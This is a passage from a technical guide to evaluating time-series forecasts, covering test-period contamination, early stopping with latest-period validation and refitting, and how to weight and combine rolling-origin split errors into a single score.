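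The test period has to start after the newest model in the comparison was released. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, set one origin at 1 January 2026 and state that every model in their test came out before it, but one of them, TimesFM-3, came out eight months after it. Ebrahim and colleagues tested 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data but before its release. TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.607 and AutoARIMA 0.540, and the difference was not significant. Ebrahim and colleagues used the August 2026 version of the data, so every method also received history that agencies may have revised since the origin.

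Forecasts registered before the outcome exists avoid both problems, because neither the model nor the analyst could have had any later data. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts in real time, and the M6 competition scored entrants on future asset prices. The registration needs an outside timestamp. Ebrahim and colleagues finished the protocol for their simulations 22 minutes before the first forecast, but the first public record of it dates from the next day. Registration is also slow, since testing a single origin at an 18-month horizon takes 18 months. It also doesn't settle which version of the outcome to score, as *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* acknowledges for the Hub's data.

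Even a test period that comes after all the training data can favour a model that trained on the same kind of data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the TimesFM models, whose training data include many Wikipedia page views, ranked 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on later page views but only 0.09 ahead on other data. This advantage is real for someone who forecasts page views, but others need a test on data like their own.

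### Checklist

1. Write down when the forecast is due, to the hour if necessary, and when each input becomes available.
2. Repeat the scaling, gap-filling, smoothing and choice of inputs at each origin, using only data up to it.
3. Replace unknown future predictors with forecasts issued by the origin, or drop them.
4. Remove training rows whose target period ends after the origin.
5. Load the data as they stood at the origin, and fix in advance which later version counts as the outcome.
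6. Compare the durations and sizes of cases in the latest test set with those in earlier ones.
7. Start the test after the release of the newest pretrained model, or report that contamination remains possible.
8. Never use the test set to decide when to stop training.
9. Overwrite everything after one origin, rerun the process, and confirm that the forecasts stay the same.

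## Early stopping with the latest periods as the validation set

Early stopping needs validation data from before the forecast origin, so that the test set does not decide when training stops. People who train neural networks on time-ordered data usually hold out the latest periods. This favours models that extrapolate well, but it also keeps the newest data out of the fit.

### Epochs, patience and the validation curve

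A neural network fits its training data by making many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. The training error tends to fall with every epoch, because the network eventually starts to fit the noise in individual observations. The validation error usually falls for a while and then rises. The validation curve plots this error against the number of epochs, and the aim of early stopping is to end training near the curve's lowest point. For boosted trees, each added tree counts as an epoch.

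The curve is rarely smooth, so a rule that stopped at the first rise would often stop too soon. Analysts therefore set a patience, the number of epochs without improvement after which training ends, and then keep the weights from the best epoch. Patience varies widely between studies. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, forecasts US share returns over the next 5 to 120 minutes with a patience of 2 epochs and a maximum of 20. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, a study of systems that recommend films, music and products, use a patience of 10 or 20 and a maximum of 300. Some analysts add a tolerance so that tiny improvements don't count. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), a study of cloud cover, sets the tolerance to a fixed fraction of the validation error after 50 preliminary iterations, which makes the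 rule nearly independent of the units of measurement.

### How the choice of validation set changes the stopping point

The figures in this table are invented. An analyst has 48 months of data and trains the same network twice with a patience of 2. The validation set is six months chosen at random in one run and months 43 to 48 in the other.

| Epoch | Validation MSE, six random months | Validation MSE, months 43–48 |
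|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 110 |
| 2 | 63 | 78 |
| 3 | 46 | 61 |
| 4 | 37 | 55 (lowest) |
| 5 | 31 | 58 |
| 6 | 32 | 66 |
| 7 | 27 | stopped |
| 8 | 24 (lowest) | |
| 9 | 25 | |
| 10 | 26 | |

With the latest months as the validation set, training ends after epoch 6 and the analyst keeps the weights from epoch 4. With randomly chosen months, the validation error rises slightly at epoch 6, but training continues because the patience is 2, and the best weights come from epoch 8.

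Networks tend to fit broad movements such as a trend first and local ups and downs later. Fitting the local movements keeps improving predictions for a randomly chosen validation month, because the months on either side of it are in the training set. It helps much less with months 43 to 48, which have training data only before them. A network that has closely fit the last few ups and downs before month 42 may project them forward and forecast those months poorly.

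The same thing happens when an analyst uses the validation set to choose between settings. For example, the analyst might have to choose between the neighbour model and the trend line for the earlier series, which rises by 0.5 per step with slowly fading noise. The table gives the average error each model would have on each validation set.

| Validation set | Neighbour model, MSE | Trend line, MSE | Lower error |
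|---|---|---|---|
| Random single periods | 0.55 | 5.26 | Neighbour model |
| Latest 3 periods | 3.14 | 5.26 | Neighbour model |
| Latest 6 periods | 6.92 | 5.26 | Trend line |
| Latest 12 periods | 18.40 | 5.26 | Trend line |

Validating on the latest periods favours models that forecast well over the length of the validation block. On this series, the neighbour model has the lower validation error when the block is four periods or fewer, and the line does when it is five or more. If the forecasts have to reach twelve periods ahead, an analyst with a four-period block would choose the neighbour model, whose MSE is 3.5 times that of the line.

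Real data also give some support for latest-period validation. Gusak and colleagues split eight datasets of user behaviour by date and trained three kinds of recommender, each with more than 100 combinations of settings. They checked whether the settings that scored well in validation also scored well on the later test period. The rank correlation averaged 0.79 when the validation set was the latest period before the test, 0.75 when it was each user's last action before the test period, and 0.74 when it was the full records of randomly chosen users. The advantage is small, and on one dataset, Amazon reviews of beauty products, both alternatives did better.

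### The cost of withholding the newest data

In the 60-month example, suppose the origin is month 48 and the validation block is six months long. The network is fitted to months 1 to 42, and its error on months 43 to 48 determines when training stops. Its forecasts for months 49 to 54 are 1 to 6 months ahead of the origin, but 7 to 12 months after the last month it was fitted to. The training lag is 7 months, but it could have been 1 if the network had been fitted to all the data up to the origin.

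How much this matters depends on how the model uses recent values. Suppose the series is a random walk with a step variance of 1 and the model's only input is the date, so the best it can do is repeat the last level it was fitted on. Its average squared error over the six forecasts is 9.5, compared with 3.5 if it had been fitted up to month 48. A model that takes the latest values as inputs can still start from the value for month 48, so only its weights are out of date.

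Zanotti's retraining tests show that this can reduce accuracy only slightly. All ten models used recent sales as inputs. On the Walmart data, models that were never refitted during a 364-day test lost less than 5% in point accuracy compared with models refitted every week. On the weekly sales from other retailers, less frequent refitting even improved accuracy significantly. Zanotti attributes these results to stable demand in both datasets. But on the Walmart data, forecasts of the range of possible sales, which retailers need for setting safety stocks, got steadily worse as refitting became rarer. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* also found point-accuracy losses below 5% without refitting, and some neural networks improved slightly when refitted less often.

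The loss in accuracy was sometimes much larger in the recommendation data. The score was NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system ranks the item a user chose next closer to the top. On the beauty reviews, where the validation block covered only about 61 of 4,424 days, the stopped model scored 0.022 on the test period. Retraining it with the validation data included raised the score to 0.040, an increase of 82%. On Diginetica, a dataset of online shopping sessions, the same step raised the score from 0.149 to 0.160. Gusak and colleagues attribute these gains to shifts in users' preferences and to the additional training data.

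*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* withheld the latest 180 days for early stopping and never refitted its neural networks, so their newest training data were 180 days old at the first forecast origin and 509 days old at the last. This lag was unusually long, and the models refitted during the test did not have it.

### When one unusual period decides

A six-month validation block from a single monthly series gives six errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the MSE calculated from v of them has a standard error of √(2/v) times its true value, which is 58% for six months and 41% for twelve. Comparisons between epochs are less noisy because every epoch is scored on the same six months. But anything unusual about those months affects every epoch's score, so the stopping point is fitted to those unusual conditions.

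*SPLICE* (2026), a study of methods for filling gaps in time series, suggests how much the stopping point can matter. The original validation region could touch or overlap the test window, so the researchers repeated the work with a validation region strictly before the gap. Across twelve datasets, the median change in error was zero, and six datasets didn't change at all. But the error rose by 50.6% on one short record of electricity used for lighting, which contains many zeros. The researchers attribute this to an unstable stopping epoch, because a leak should have pushed the errors in one direction and these moved both ways. They used only one random seed for this check.

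A long validation block can still lack the conditions that matter. The 180 days in the electricity benchmark ran from 27 December 2023 to 23 June 2024, so they did not include the start of a heating season. The abrupt start of the heating season in December 2024 produced the largest errors of the test year. Every model failed to predict it, including those with no stopping rule, so a better validation set might not have helped. The insurance network discussed later failed in a similar way when inflation jumped after its training stopped.

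### When the validation horizon differs from the one that matters

If the analyst keeps the stopped network, even an ordinary latest-period block tests it at shorter horizons than it has to forecast. In the 60-month example, months 43 to 48 test the network's forecasts 1 to 6 months past its training data, but it then has to forecast 7 to 12 months past that data. In what Cai and Ye call validation bias, the validation data lie closer to the training data than the test data do, so they show less of the change that occurs by the test period.

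*TS-RSI* (2026), a study of self-improving forecasting programs, describes a program that added a correction pulling forecasts towards the average level of the training period. The correction reduced validation error by 6% on electricity transformer readings and weather data, but increased test error by 46% and 15% respectively. Such a correction helps when the level is stable but hurts when it drifts, and the validation data came too soon after the training data to show the drift.

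The researchers then fitted the correction leaving a gap before the validation data as long as the one in actual use. For one long horizon on the transformer data, the apparent 9.6% improvement became a 2.6% deterioration, and the system correctly dropped the correction. But this worked only for the program they had developed it on. With other programs, the test error on the transformer data still rose by 12 to 50% at long horizons while the validation error fell, and on the weather data every program did 14 to 23% worse.

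*KALEIDO* (2026), which adapts an image model to forecasting, had the same trouble with long horizons on transformer data. Drift between the validation and test periods changed which of its candidate forecasters were accurate. The paper tried seven ways to detect this without the test data, including measures of input drift, and all failed. *KALEIDO* instead reserves a fixed share of the combined forecast for an anchor, which limits the worst losses but slightly reduces accuracy elsewhere.

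These failures show a limit of any validation scheme. Past data can show how a model performs under changes that have already happened, but the next change may be of a different kind.

### Cai and Ye's comparison of validation splits

Cai and Ye used the eight datasets of the *TabReD* benchmark to measure how much the training lag and the validation bias each worsened test performance. They always tested on data from after a fixed training date and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation sets.

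They compared four designs, labelled (a) to (d):

- **(a) and (b)** had the same validation and test sets, but (b) trained on data closer to the test period, so it had a shorter training lag.
- **(a) and (c)** had the same training and test sets, but the validation data in (c) lay closer to the training data, so (c) had more validation bias.
- **(b) and (d)** had the same training lag and the same distance between training and validation data, but (d) took its validation data from before the training period instead of after it.

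They tested three models: MLP-PLR, a plain neural network with learned encodings of numerical inputs; ModernNCA, which looks up similar training cases; and TabM, which averages several plain networks. The table shows the average improvement over design (c) across the eight datasets.

| Design | MLP-PLR | ModernNCA | TabM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) less validation bias | 0.51% | 0.44% | 0.83% | 0.59% |
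| (b) less bias and shorter lag | 2.09% | 2.63% | 1.90% | 2.21% |
| (d) as (b), with validation before training | 1.06% | 1.49% | 1.34% | 1.30% |

Reducing the validation bias, from (c) to (a), gained 0.59%. Reducing the training lag, from (a) to (b), gained another 1.62%. Moving the validation set to the other side of the training data, from (b) to (d), lost 0.91%, less than the gain from the shorter lag.

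Almost all of the 1.62% average gain comes from two of the eight datasets, house prices and a set of retail offers. On house prices, the shorter lag cut ModernNCA's RMSE by 14%. On most of the other datasets the change was below half a percent, and on the weather data all three models were slightly worse with the shorter lag. Cai and Ye identify house prices and retail offers as the two datasets whose records are spread most unevenly over time. An analyst with a steady stream of records should probably expect a much smaller gain than 1.62%.

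They also compared three complete ways of choosing the validation set, using eleven models. The baseline was the original *TabReD* split, which uses the latest data before the training date for validation. Cai and Ye's own split trains on the newest data and uses the oldest for validation.

| Validation set | Average improvement in test score | Increase in standard deviation of test scores |
|---|---|---|
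| Latest period (*TabReD*) | baseline | baseline |
| Random | 2.17% | 154% |
| Oldest period (Cai and Ye) | 2.18% | 16.7% |

On average, a random validation set produced better forecasts of the future than the latest-period one. This result does not support random test sets, because every score in the table comes from data after the training date, and Cai and Ye used the random rows only to choose settings and stopping points. For that purpose, the validation error only has to be lowest at about the right epoch, which can happen with a random set even when its error estimate is far too optimistic. A random set also leaves most of the newest rows in training.

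The measured instability of the random split includes the effect of the shuffle as well as the seed, because Cai and Ye ran it on three different shuffles with 15 random seeds each and measured the spread over all 45 results. The spread increased most for two kinds of boosted trees, by 616% for LightGBM and 456% for XGBoost, and hardly at all for two of the neural networks. The extra variation is real for an analyst who shuffles once, because a different shuffle would have produced a different model.

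Part of the average improvement is also less useful than it looks. Cai and Ye's split improved a simple network without special encodings by 3.5% on average, but more than half of this gain came from a loan-default dataset on which the network's AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, where random guessing would give 0.5.

Using the oldest data for validation works if the data change at a steady rate, so that a model is about as wrong one year before its training period as one year after it. To check this, Cai and Ye measured how much the inputs differed between dates, and found that the difference depended mainly on the time between them. The assumption fails when records are unevenly spread. On the retail offers, moving the validation set from after to before the training data lowered the AUC by 4 to 5%. The assumption is also doubtful for a series that recently changed direction, because the oldest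 data contain no sign of the change.

*TabReD* also differs from the forecasting problems in earlier sections because its rows describe separate cases, such as a delivery or a loan, and the model gets a full set of inputs for each. A random validation set can do more harm to a network that has to extend a trend from dates alone. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025), a later paper by Cai and Ye, notes that temporal tabular data has no standard training protocol and reports results under all three validation schemes.

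### Remedies

Each remedy still provides a way to choose the stopping point and is meant to reduce the harm from withholding data. This table shows them applied to the 60-month series at origin 48.

| Approach | Last month fitted | Training lag (months) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stopped network, 6-month block | 42 | 7 | 1 |
| Keep the stopped network, 3-month block | 45 | 4 | 1 |
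| Average five stopped networks, 6-month block | 42 | 7 | 5 |
| Refit on all data for the epochs found | 48 | 1 | 2 |
| Refit for the median of three blocks | 48 | 1 | 4 |
| Validate on the oldest 6 months | 48 | 1 | 1 |

To refit, the analyst finds the best number of epochs with the latest months withheld, then trains a new network on all the data for that many epochs. This removes the extra training lag and most of the validation bias, because the new network forecasts 1 to 6 months past its training data, as the stopped network did in validation.

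Chalvatzis refits in this way at every origin. To forecast January 2025, one version trains on May to October 2024 and validates on November and December. A new network with the same starting weights then trains on all eight months for the chosen number of epochs, with input scaling recalculated on those months. Across 22 test months and twelve versions, there were 264 refits. The chosen number of epochs ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 4, and no run reached the maximum of 20. All twelve versions refit, so the study doesn't show how much refitting adds.

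The recommendation study does show it, and also shows that refitting makes the choice of validation set less important. On the Diginetica data, latest-period validation scored 0.149 before refitting and 0.160 after, while random-user validation scored 0.159 before and 0.158 after. For both schemes, the ranking of settings stayed similar after refitting, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. Refitting helped least, and often did harm, when the validation set was each user's last action.

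After refitting, no validation data remain to show whether the new network has trained for too long. The right number of epochs may also change with the amount of data. Going from 42 to 48 months puts 14% more adjustments into each epoch, and going from six to eight months, as Chalvatzis does, adds a third. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) proves that this can matter, using a tiny network with a choice between no training step and one. Ten-fold cross-validation ranks the two options correctly for networks trained on nine tenths of the data, but it picks the worse one for the network trained on all the data. The loss from this mistake does not shrink as the dataset and the number of inputs grow together. The example is deliberately extreme, but it suggests keeping the validation block small relative to the training set if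 the analyst plans to refit.

To reduce the influence of one unusual block, the analyst can find the best number of epochs for each of several successive blocks and refit for the median. If three blocks give 4, 5 and 19 epochs, the median is 5, whereas the mean is 9.3. Chalvatzis does this in three of the twelve versions, with blocks of two months each. For January 2025, the blocks were July–August, September–October and November–December 2024.

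Using the median cut the largest number of epochs from 11 to 6 with six months of history, and from 12 to 9 with twelve months. Finding the stopping points took about three times as much training. The effect on accuracy was mixed. A one-block version was the most accurate for forecasts 5 to 15 minutes ahead, three-block versions for 20 to 30 minutes, and one-block versions again for 60 and 120 minutes. Chalvatzis identified these versions after seeing the test results and used a single set of starting weights, so the differences may not recur in another test.

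Shortening the validation block to three months cuts the training lag from 7 months to 4, but raises the standard error of the block's MSE to 82% of the true value. It also favours models that are good at very short horizons, as the table for the trend series shows. A shorter block therefore suits analysts who need forecasts only a few periods ahead and have many related series, so that the block still contains many errors. One event can still affect all the series at once, as the cold week in December did in all the Erbil houses.

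Averaging the forecasts of networks with different random starting weights reduces the part of the error that comes from chance in training. This part was small in the electricity benchmark, where the spread between three seeds was at most 0.016 on a scaled error of about 0.7 for weekly forecasts. All three seeds used the same 180 days for validation, so averaging them could not correct for anything unusual about those days. It also did not shorten the training lag.

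Combining networks trained on different periods makes the forecast less dependent on any one period. Chalvatzis averaged all twelve versions, which differ in training history. The average beat each individual version for forecasts 15, 20 and 25 minutes ahead, but not at the other five horizons.

If the analyst plans to average the networks, stopping them together may work better. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared stopping each network at its own best epoch with stopping all of them when the validation loss of their combined prediction was lowest. Joint stopping gave lower classification errors with every way it tested of choosing the validation data, but this result may not carry over fully to forecasting.

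Averaging within one training run takes less computation. According to *ReNF* (2025), the validation and test errors of forecasting networks often move in conflicting directions during training, especially on small datasets, and early stopping then saves a poor model. The researchers therefore keep a second copy of the network, whose weights are a moving average of the weights at successive training steps. They use this copy for both early stopping and forecasting, and report that its validation and test errors agree better. Since this method needs no extra training run, it is easy to combine with refitting.

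### Early stopping inside a rolling-origin evaluation

For a single series with a trend, refitting is usually the best place to start. In the rolling-origin loop, the stopping rule then belongs inside `fit(train)`, like scaling and gap-filling:

```
fit(train):
    late  = last v periods of train
    early = the rest of train
    E     = best epoch when training on early, validating on late
    return new network trained on all of train for E epochs
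```

Each origin has its own validation block, number of epochs and refit. The seven origins of the 60-month example need 14 training runs, or 28 if the number of epochs is the median from three blocks. At the first origin, month 36, a six-month block leaves only 30 months for finding the stopping point, and three successive blocks leave 18 for the earliest of them. Learning a yearly pattern takes at least two years of data, so the median method would require a later first origin.

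The block length v should match the longest horizon that matters, as far as the data allow. If the analyst decides to keep the stopped network, for example because training takes days, the validation block should start after a gap as long as the training lag in use. In the six-month case, the analyst fits on months 1 to 36 and validates on months 43 to 48 to choose the settings, then trains on months 1 to 42 for the forecasts.

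The test errors from this loop include the effect of the stopping rule. If an analyst tries several values of v or of the patience and keeps the one with the lowest test error, the analyst has used the test periods as validation data. The analyst then needs a final test block that was not used in the choice.

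## Combining the split errors into one weighted test error

A rolling-origin evaluation gives one error for every split, but someone choosing between two models usually wants a single figure for each. The general formula is a weighted average:

E = Σ wₖEₖ, with Σ wₖ = 1

Here Eₖ is the error on split k, usually its MSE, wₖ is the weight the analyst gives that split, and Σ means the sum over all splits. Equal weights are a common default. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, takes the plain average of the split errors and picks the model with the lowest average.

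### Size weights

Suppose split k contains nₖ scored forecasts and all the splits together contain N. If each split's weight is its share of the forecasts, wₖ = nₖ / N, then nₖ cancels:

E = Σ (nₖ / N) × (sum of squared errors in split k) / nₖ = (sum of all squared errors) / N

Weighting each split's error by the size of its test set gives the same result as pooling, which means taking one plain average over all the forecasts. Equal weights also give this result if every test set has the same size. The two weightings give different results when the data end before the last test set is full, or when the number of cases changes from one period to the next.

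### One pair of models, two winners

Suppose an analyst uses the 60-month series to forecast the next 12 months from months 30, 42 and 54. The data end at month 60, so the last split has only six months to score. The errors in this example are invented.

| Origin | Test months | Forecasts | Model A, MSE | Model B, MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31–42 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 42 | 43–54 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
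| 54 | 55–60 | 6 | 25 | 14 |

Weighting each split by the size of its test set gives A an error of (12 × 4 + 12 × 9 + 6 × 25) / 30 = 10.2 and B an error of (12 × 10 + 12 × 10 + 6 × 14) / 30 = 10.8. Other weights can reverse the order. For example, equal weights give A an error of 12.7 and B an error of 11.3.

| Weights | Model A | Model B | Lower | What the total estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
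| Size: 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 10.2 | 10.8 | A | Error of a forecast picked at random from the 30 |
| Equal: 1/3 each | 12.67 | 11.33 | B | Error in a test period picked at random from the three |
| Recency: 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 17.43 | 12.29 | B | Error in the next period, if it will resemble the latest one most |

The result depends on the last split. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, B wins once the last split has more than 24% of the weight. Size weights give it only 20%, for no better reason than that the data ran out halfway through the year. Somebody planning the next year should worry that A's error has grown from 4 to 9 to 25, which none of the three totals reveals. (Whether a gap of 0.6 over 30 forecasts could be chance is a question for the next section.)

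Uneven weights also make the total noisier. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the variance of the total is proportional to Σ wₖ²/nₖ, which is 1/30 for size weights, 1/27 for equal weights and about 1/16 for the recency weights. The recency weights emphasize the last six months so heavily that the total is as uncertain as a plain average of about 16 forecasts. By the formula in the previous section, its standard error is 35% of the true value, compared with 26% for size weights.

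### When recent splits deserve more weight

Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studied this trade-off for sliding windows and proved an upper bound on the accuracy lost by using a given set of weights to choose a model. One part of the bound shrinks as weight moves towards recent splits, because they resemble the future more closely. A second part, which accounts for noise, grows as the weight concentrates on fewer splits and shrinks with more observations per period.

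Baranovski compared equal weights, the last split alone, and a half-life rule that halves a split's weight each time it gets one training window older. The first test on real data used US earnings from 1975 to 2025 to choose among five simple models, each predicting hourly pay from one characteristic, such as education or age. A worker's sex was the best predictor through 1982, and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers sampled per year, the last split alone was the quickest to switch to education. The half-life rule took until 1988, and equal weights until 1990. With 100 workers or fewer per year, the last split alone was so noisy that its loss was three to four times that of the half-life rule.

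The second test used US flight delays from 2010 to 2025, where the departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. When another predictor was best, it usually stayed best for only a month or two. Equal weights did best with 250 or more flights per month, and using only the last split did worst because it kept responding to changes that were about to end. It still lost when Baranovski scored every split on all the flights, so noise was not the cause.

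The half-life rule was never the worst of the three in either test, so it is a reasonable compromise when the analyst doesn't know whether changes will last. But at 250 flights per month, its loss was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate. The theory also assumes independent observations, so it doesn't cover a single autocorrelated series such as monthly sales, and it requires the analyst to fix the weights before seeing the data.

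With an expanding window, there is a reason to give later splits more weight even when nothing drifts, because their models train on more data and are closer to the one that will go into use. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) suggests weights proportional to the number of training observations as a rule of thumb. For the seven origins of the earlier 60-month layout, this gives 11% to the first split and 17% to the last, whereas halving the weight with each step back would give the last one 50%. According to the paper, such exponential weights produce too much variance because they put nearly all the weight on a fixed number of recent observations, however long the series. Its theory, like Baranovski's, concerns independent observations.

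Weighting recent origins more heavily made little difference in one large practical test. An entry to the M4 competition, *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018), used rolling-origin errors to decide how much each model contributed to a combined forecast. Exponential weights favoring later origins slightly improved on a plain mean, but only for daily and yearly series.

For a single monthly series with a few dozen test errors, we would weight each split's error by the size of its test set and show the latest split's error next to the total. Strong recency weights make more sense when each period contains thousands of cases and the analyst has reason to think a recent change will last.

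### Averaging first or taking the root first

Analysts usually report the RMSE, so they have to decide whether to take the square root before or after averaging across the splits. The split RMSEs are 2, 3 and 5 for model A and 3.16, 3.16 and 3.74 for model B.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of the pooled MSE | 3.19 | 3.29 | A |
| Root of the equally weighted MSE | 3.56 | 3.37 | B |
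| Mean of the three RMSEs | 3.33 | 3.36 | A |

The last two rows both give each split a third of the weight, but the winner differs between them. The average of the split MSEs equals the square of the mean RMSE plus the variance of the split RMSEs. For A, that is 11.11 + 1.56 = 12.67. Averaging the MSEs therefore penalizes uneven performance across splits, unlike averaging the RMSEs. To estimate the RMSE over all forecasts, the analyst should pool the squared errors before taking the square root of their mean.

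Most studies can't be reproduced unless they state this order. *HiSTOR* (2026), a method for predicting how patients respond to treatment over time, states it for its test on simulated cancer patients. It averages the squared errors across patients at each time point, averages the results across time points, and then takes the root. Each time point therefore counts equally, even if few patients remain at the later ones.

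The choice of weights affects other measures too. Baygin and colleagues give an example with two test sets, one of 10 cases and one of 90. A classifier is right on 90% of the small set and 80% of the large one, so its accuracy is 85% if the sets count equally and 81% if the cases do. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were real with the share of real cases that were flagged, is instead lower when the sets count equally, at 73.3% compared with 79.6% when the cases are pooled. They think equal weights are appropriate when the groups matter equally, for example when each group is a hospital.

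R² is particularly sensitive to how the splits are combined, because each split has its own variance in the denominator. Suppose a model has an MSE of 4 on each of two test sets with equal size and equal mean, and the actual values have a variance of 40 in one and 5 in the other. The R² values are 0.90 and 0.20, which average 0.55, but the pooled R² is 0.82. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) treats pooling and averaging as separate estimators, and a reader needs to know which one a study used.

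### Overlapping test windows

As in the earlier 60-month layout, a plain average of the errors counts some dates several times when the step is shorter than the horizon. *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) forecasts one to six months ahead from 13 consecutive origins, which gives 78 forecasts per series over the last 18 months. The first and last of those months are forecast once each, and the middle eight are forecast six times each. Those eight months make up 44% of the test period but 62% of the forecasts. The newest month, probably the most informative about the future, makes up 1.3% of the forecasts.

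To give each date the same weight, the analyst can average the squared errors for each date first and then average over the dates. For the shop's persistence forecasts, this raises the MSE from 42.5 to 44.7. As a side effect, it gives extra weight to the only forecast for the first test month, made one month ahead, and the only forecast for the last, made at the longest horizon.

Overlap can also distort a comparison between horizons. In the 18-month example, the one-month-ahead forecasts cover test months 1 to 13 and the six-month-ahead forecasts cover months 6 to 18. If month 16 was unusual, it affects the errors only at the longer horizons. Comparing the horizons on months 6 to 13, which all of them cover, removes this problem but leaves out five forecasts per horizon.

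### Long horizons dominate the average

Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a plain average mostly reflects the furthest forecasts. On the earlier random walk, the expected squared errors of persistence at horizons 1 to 12 add up to 78. Horizons 9 to 12 contribute 42, or 54%, while horizons 1 to 3 contribute 6, or 8%. Halving the squared error at the first three horizons therefore lowers the average by 3.8%, less than the 5.4% gained by cutting it by a tenth at the last four.

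The analyst can set weights for the horizons just as for the splits. The shop owner who reorders every month would give the one-month horizon all the weight. The analyst can also divide the model's MSE at each horizon by the MSE of persistence and average the ratios. A 10% improvement over persistence then counts the same at every horizon.

Kaźmierska-Zatoń and Zatoń (2011), in *Measuring the Quality of Multiperiod Rolling Competing Forecasts*, gave more weight to quarterly forecasts made further ahead, because they argued that an accurate early forecast deserves more credit. The weights were 0.4 for forecasts made four quarters ahead, 0.3 for three, 0.2 for two and 0.1 for one. However, these weights also raise the penalty for early misses, which are already the largest. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the four-quarter forecasts would contribute 47% of the total weighted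 absolute error and the one-quarter forecasts 6%.

One test of the weights used six invented forecasting teams predicting Poland's economic growth in 2009. The horizon weights stayed the same, and only the way of measuring and scoring errors changed. Three different teams came first across the six scoring systems. A team of pessimistic experts won under four of the systems but came fifth under one that measured errors relative to the average forecast of all the teams. The financial crisis made 2009 an unusual year, so the pessimists' wins are weak evidence of their skill in general.

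### Averaging over many series

A retailer's test may cover thousands of products, and those with the largest sales dominate a plain average of the errors. As an example, two models each forecast two products and are scored by the mean absolute error (MAE) and by the MASE defined earlier.

| | Naive error in training | Model X, MAE | Model Y, MAE | Model X, MASE | Model Y, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
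| Best-seller | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Slow seller | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 47 | 50.5 | 1.45 | 0.75 |

X does best on the plain average because of its 10% advantage on the best-seller. Scaling the errors shows that X's errors on the slow seller are twice the naive error. Scaled errors suit someone who wants a method that works across products. If the retailer cares about total units misjudged, the unscaled average is closer to the goal.

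The scale has to come from data before the origin, so it changes as the origin moves. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a description of Nixtla's forecasting libraries, recomputes the MASE denominator at each of its three origins and takes unweighted means over series and origins. It also reports a weighted score from the M5 forecasting competition, but only for the final origin, because the organizers defined their weights for one test window.

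Scaling can also fail when a product hardly sold during training, because the denominator is then close to zero and that product's error can outweigh those of all the others combined. If sales jump tenfold just after the origin, the denominator still reflects the old level. Hewamalage and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to find a scaling that works for every kind of series. They point out that taking the median over series limits the influence of outliers, while the mean helps to reveal them. They also warn that because the geometric mean multiplies the errors together, a model with a perfect score on one series can come out best even if it does badly on all the others. These problems make it worth computing more than one summary.

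### Adding the spread across splits

Halkiewicz and Stachowicz, in *An aggregated metrics framework for multicriteria model validation using rolling origin evaluation*, propose three measures for risk models that have to work in several scenarios. These are a weighted sum of errors, a weighted aggregate measure, and a measure that combines the error with its standard deviation to reward steady performance. Their case study forecasts economic growth under a baseline, an adverse and a prosperous scenario, with weights modelled on a bank supervisor's priorities. The best model can differ depending on whether the user cares most about accuracy, balance between scenarios or stability. Halkiewicz and Stachowicz also give versions of the measures with an extra penalty for errors that occur in several scenarios at once.

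The simplest measure of this type adds the standard deviation of the split errors to their mean, though the paper's formula may differ. On the RMSEs above, A scores 3.33 + 1.25 = 4.58 and B scores 3.36 + 0.27 = 3.63. Their means are almost equal, so B scores better because its errors vary less across splits.

However, penalizing spread can give a better model a worse score. Suppose one model has an MSE of 10 in all three splits, and another has 2, 10 and 10. The second is never worse, but its mean plus standard deviation is 7.33 + 3.77 = 11.1, compared with 10 for the first. The spread also depends on how hard the test periods were to forecast, not only on the model. We would therefore report the spread, or the worst split, separately from the average.

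### Using the training errors as well

*Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity* (Staněk, 2021) uses errors on the training data, which forecasters normally ignore. A test on a few recent periods may give a high error only because those periods contained large surprises. A model refitted with those periods in its training data will also fit them badly, which shows that they were hard to forecast.

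For example, suppose a model fitted on periods 1 to 16 has a test MSE of 25 on periods 17 to 20. When refitted on periods 5 to 20, it has a training MSE of 20 on periods 17 to 20, the last four in its training window. The first fit had a training MSE of only 10 on its own last four training periods, 13 to 16. In a stationary series, these two training errors have the same expected value, so the difference of 10 suggests that periods 17 to 20 were unusually hard to predict. In Staněk's illustration with a series of this length, the weighting subtracts about 0.79 times this difference from the test error, which gives 25 − 0.79 × 10 = 17.1. (The full method also makes smaller corrections with earlier periods.) The sum in the general formula now includes training errors, some with negative weights. The weights on training errors at the same position in the window add up to zero, so including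 these errors doesn't change the expected total.

Staněk proves that, for a stationary series, the best weights for combining the split errors give the lowest variance of any unbiased linear estimate. The proof covers training windows of fixed length. The best weights depend on correlations between errors, which the analyst has to estimate. Estimating them poorly reduces the gain but doesn't introduce bias. In simulations of an autoregressive series, the weights reduced the variance of the estimated error by about 60% when a third of the data was used for testing, and by about 90% when a tenth was.

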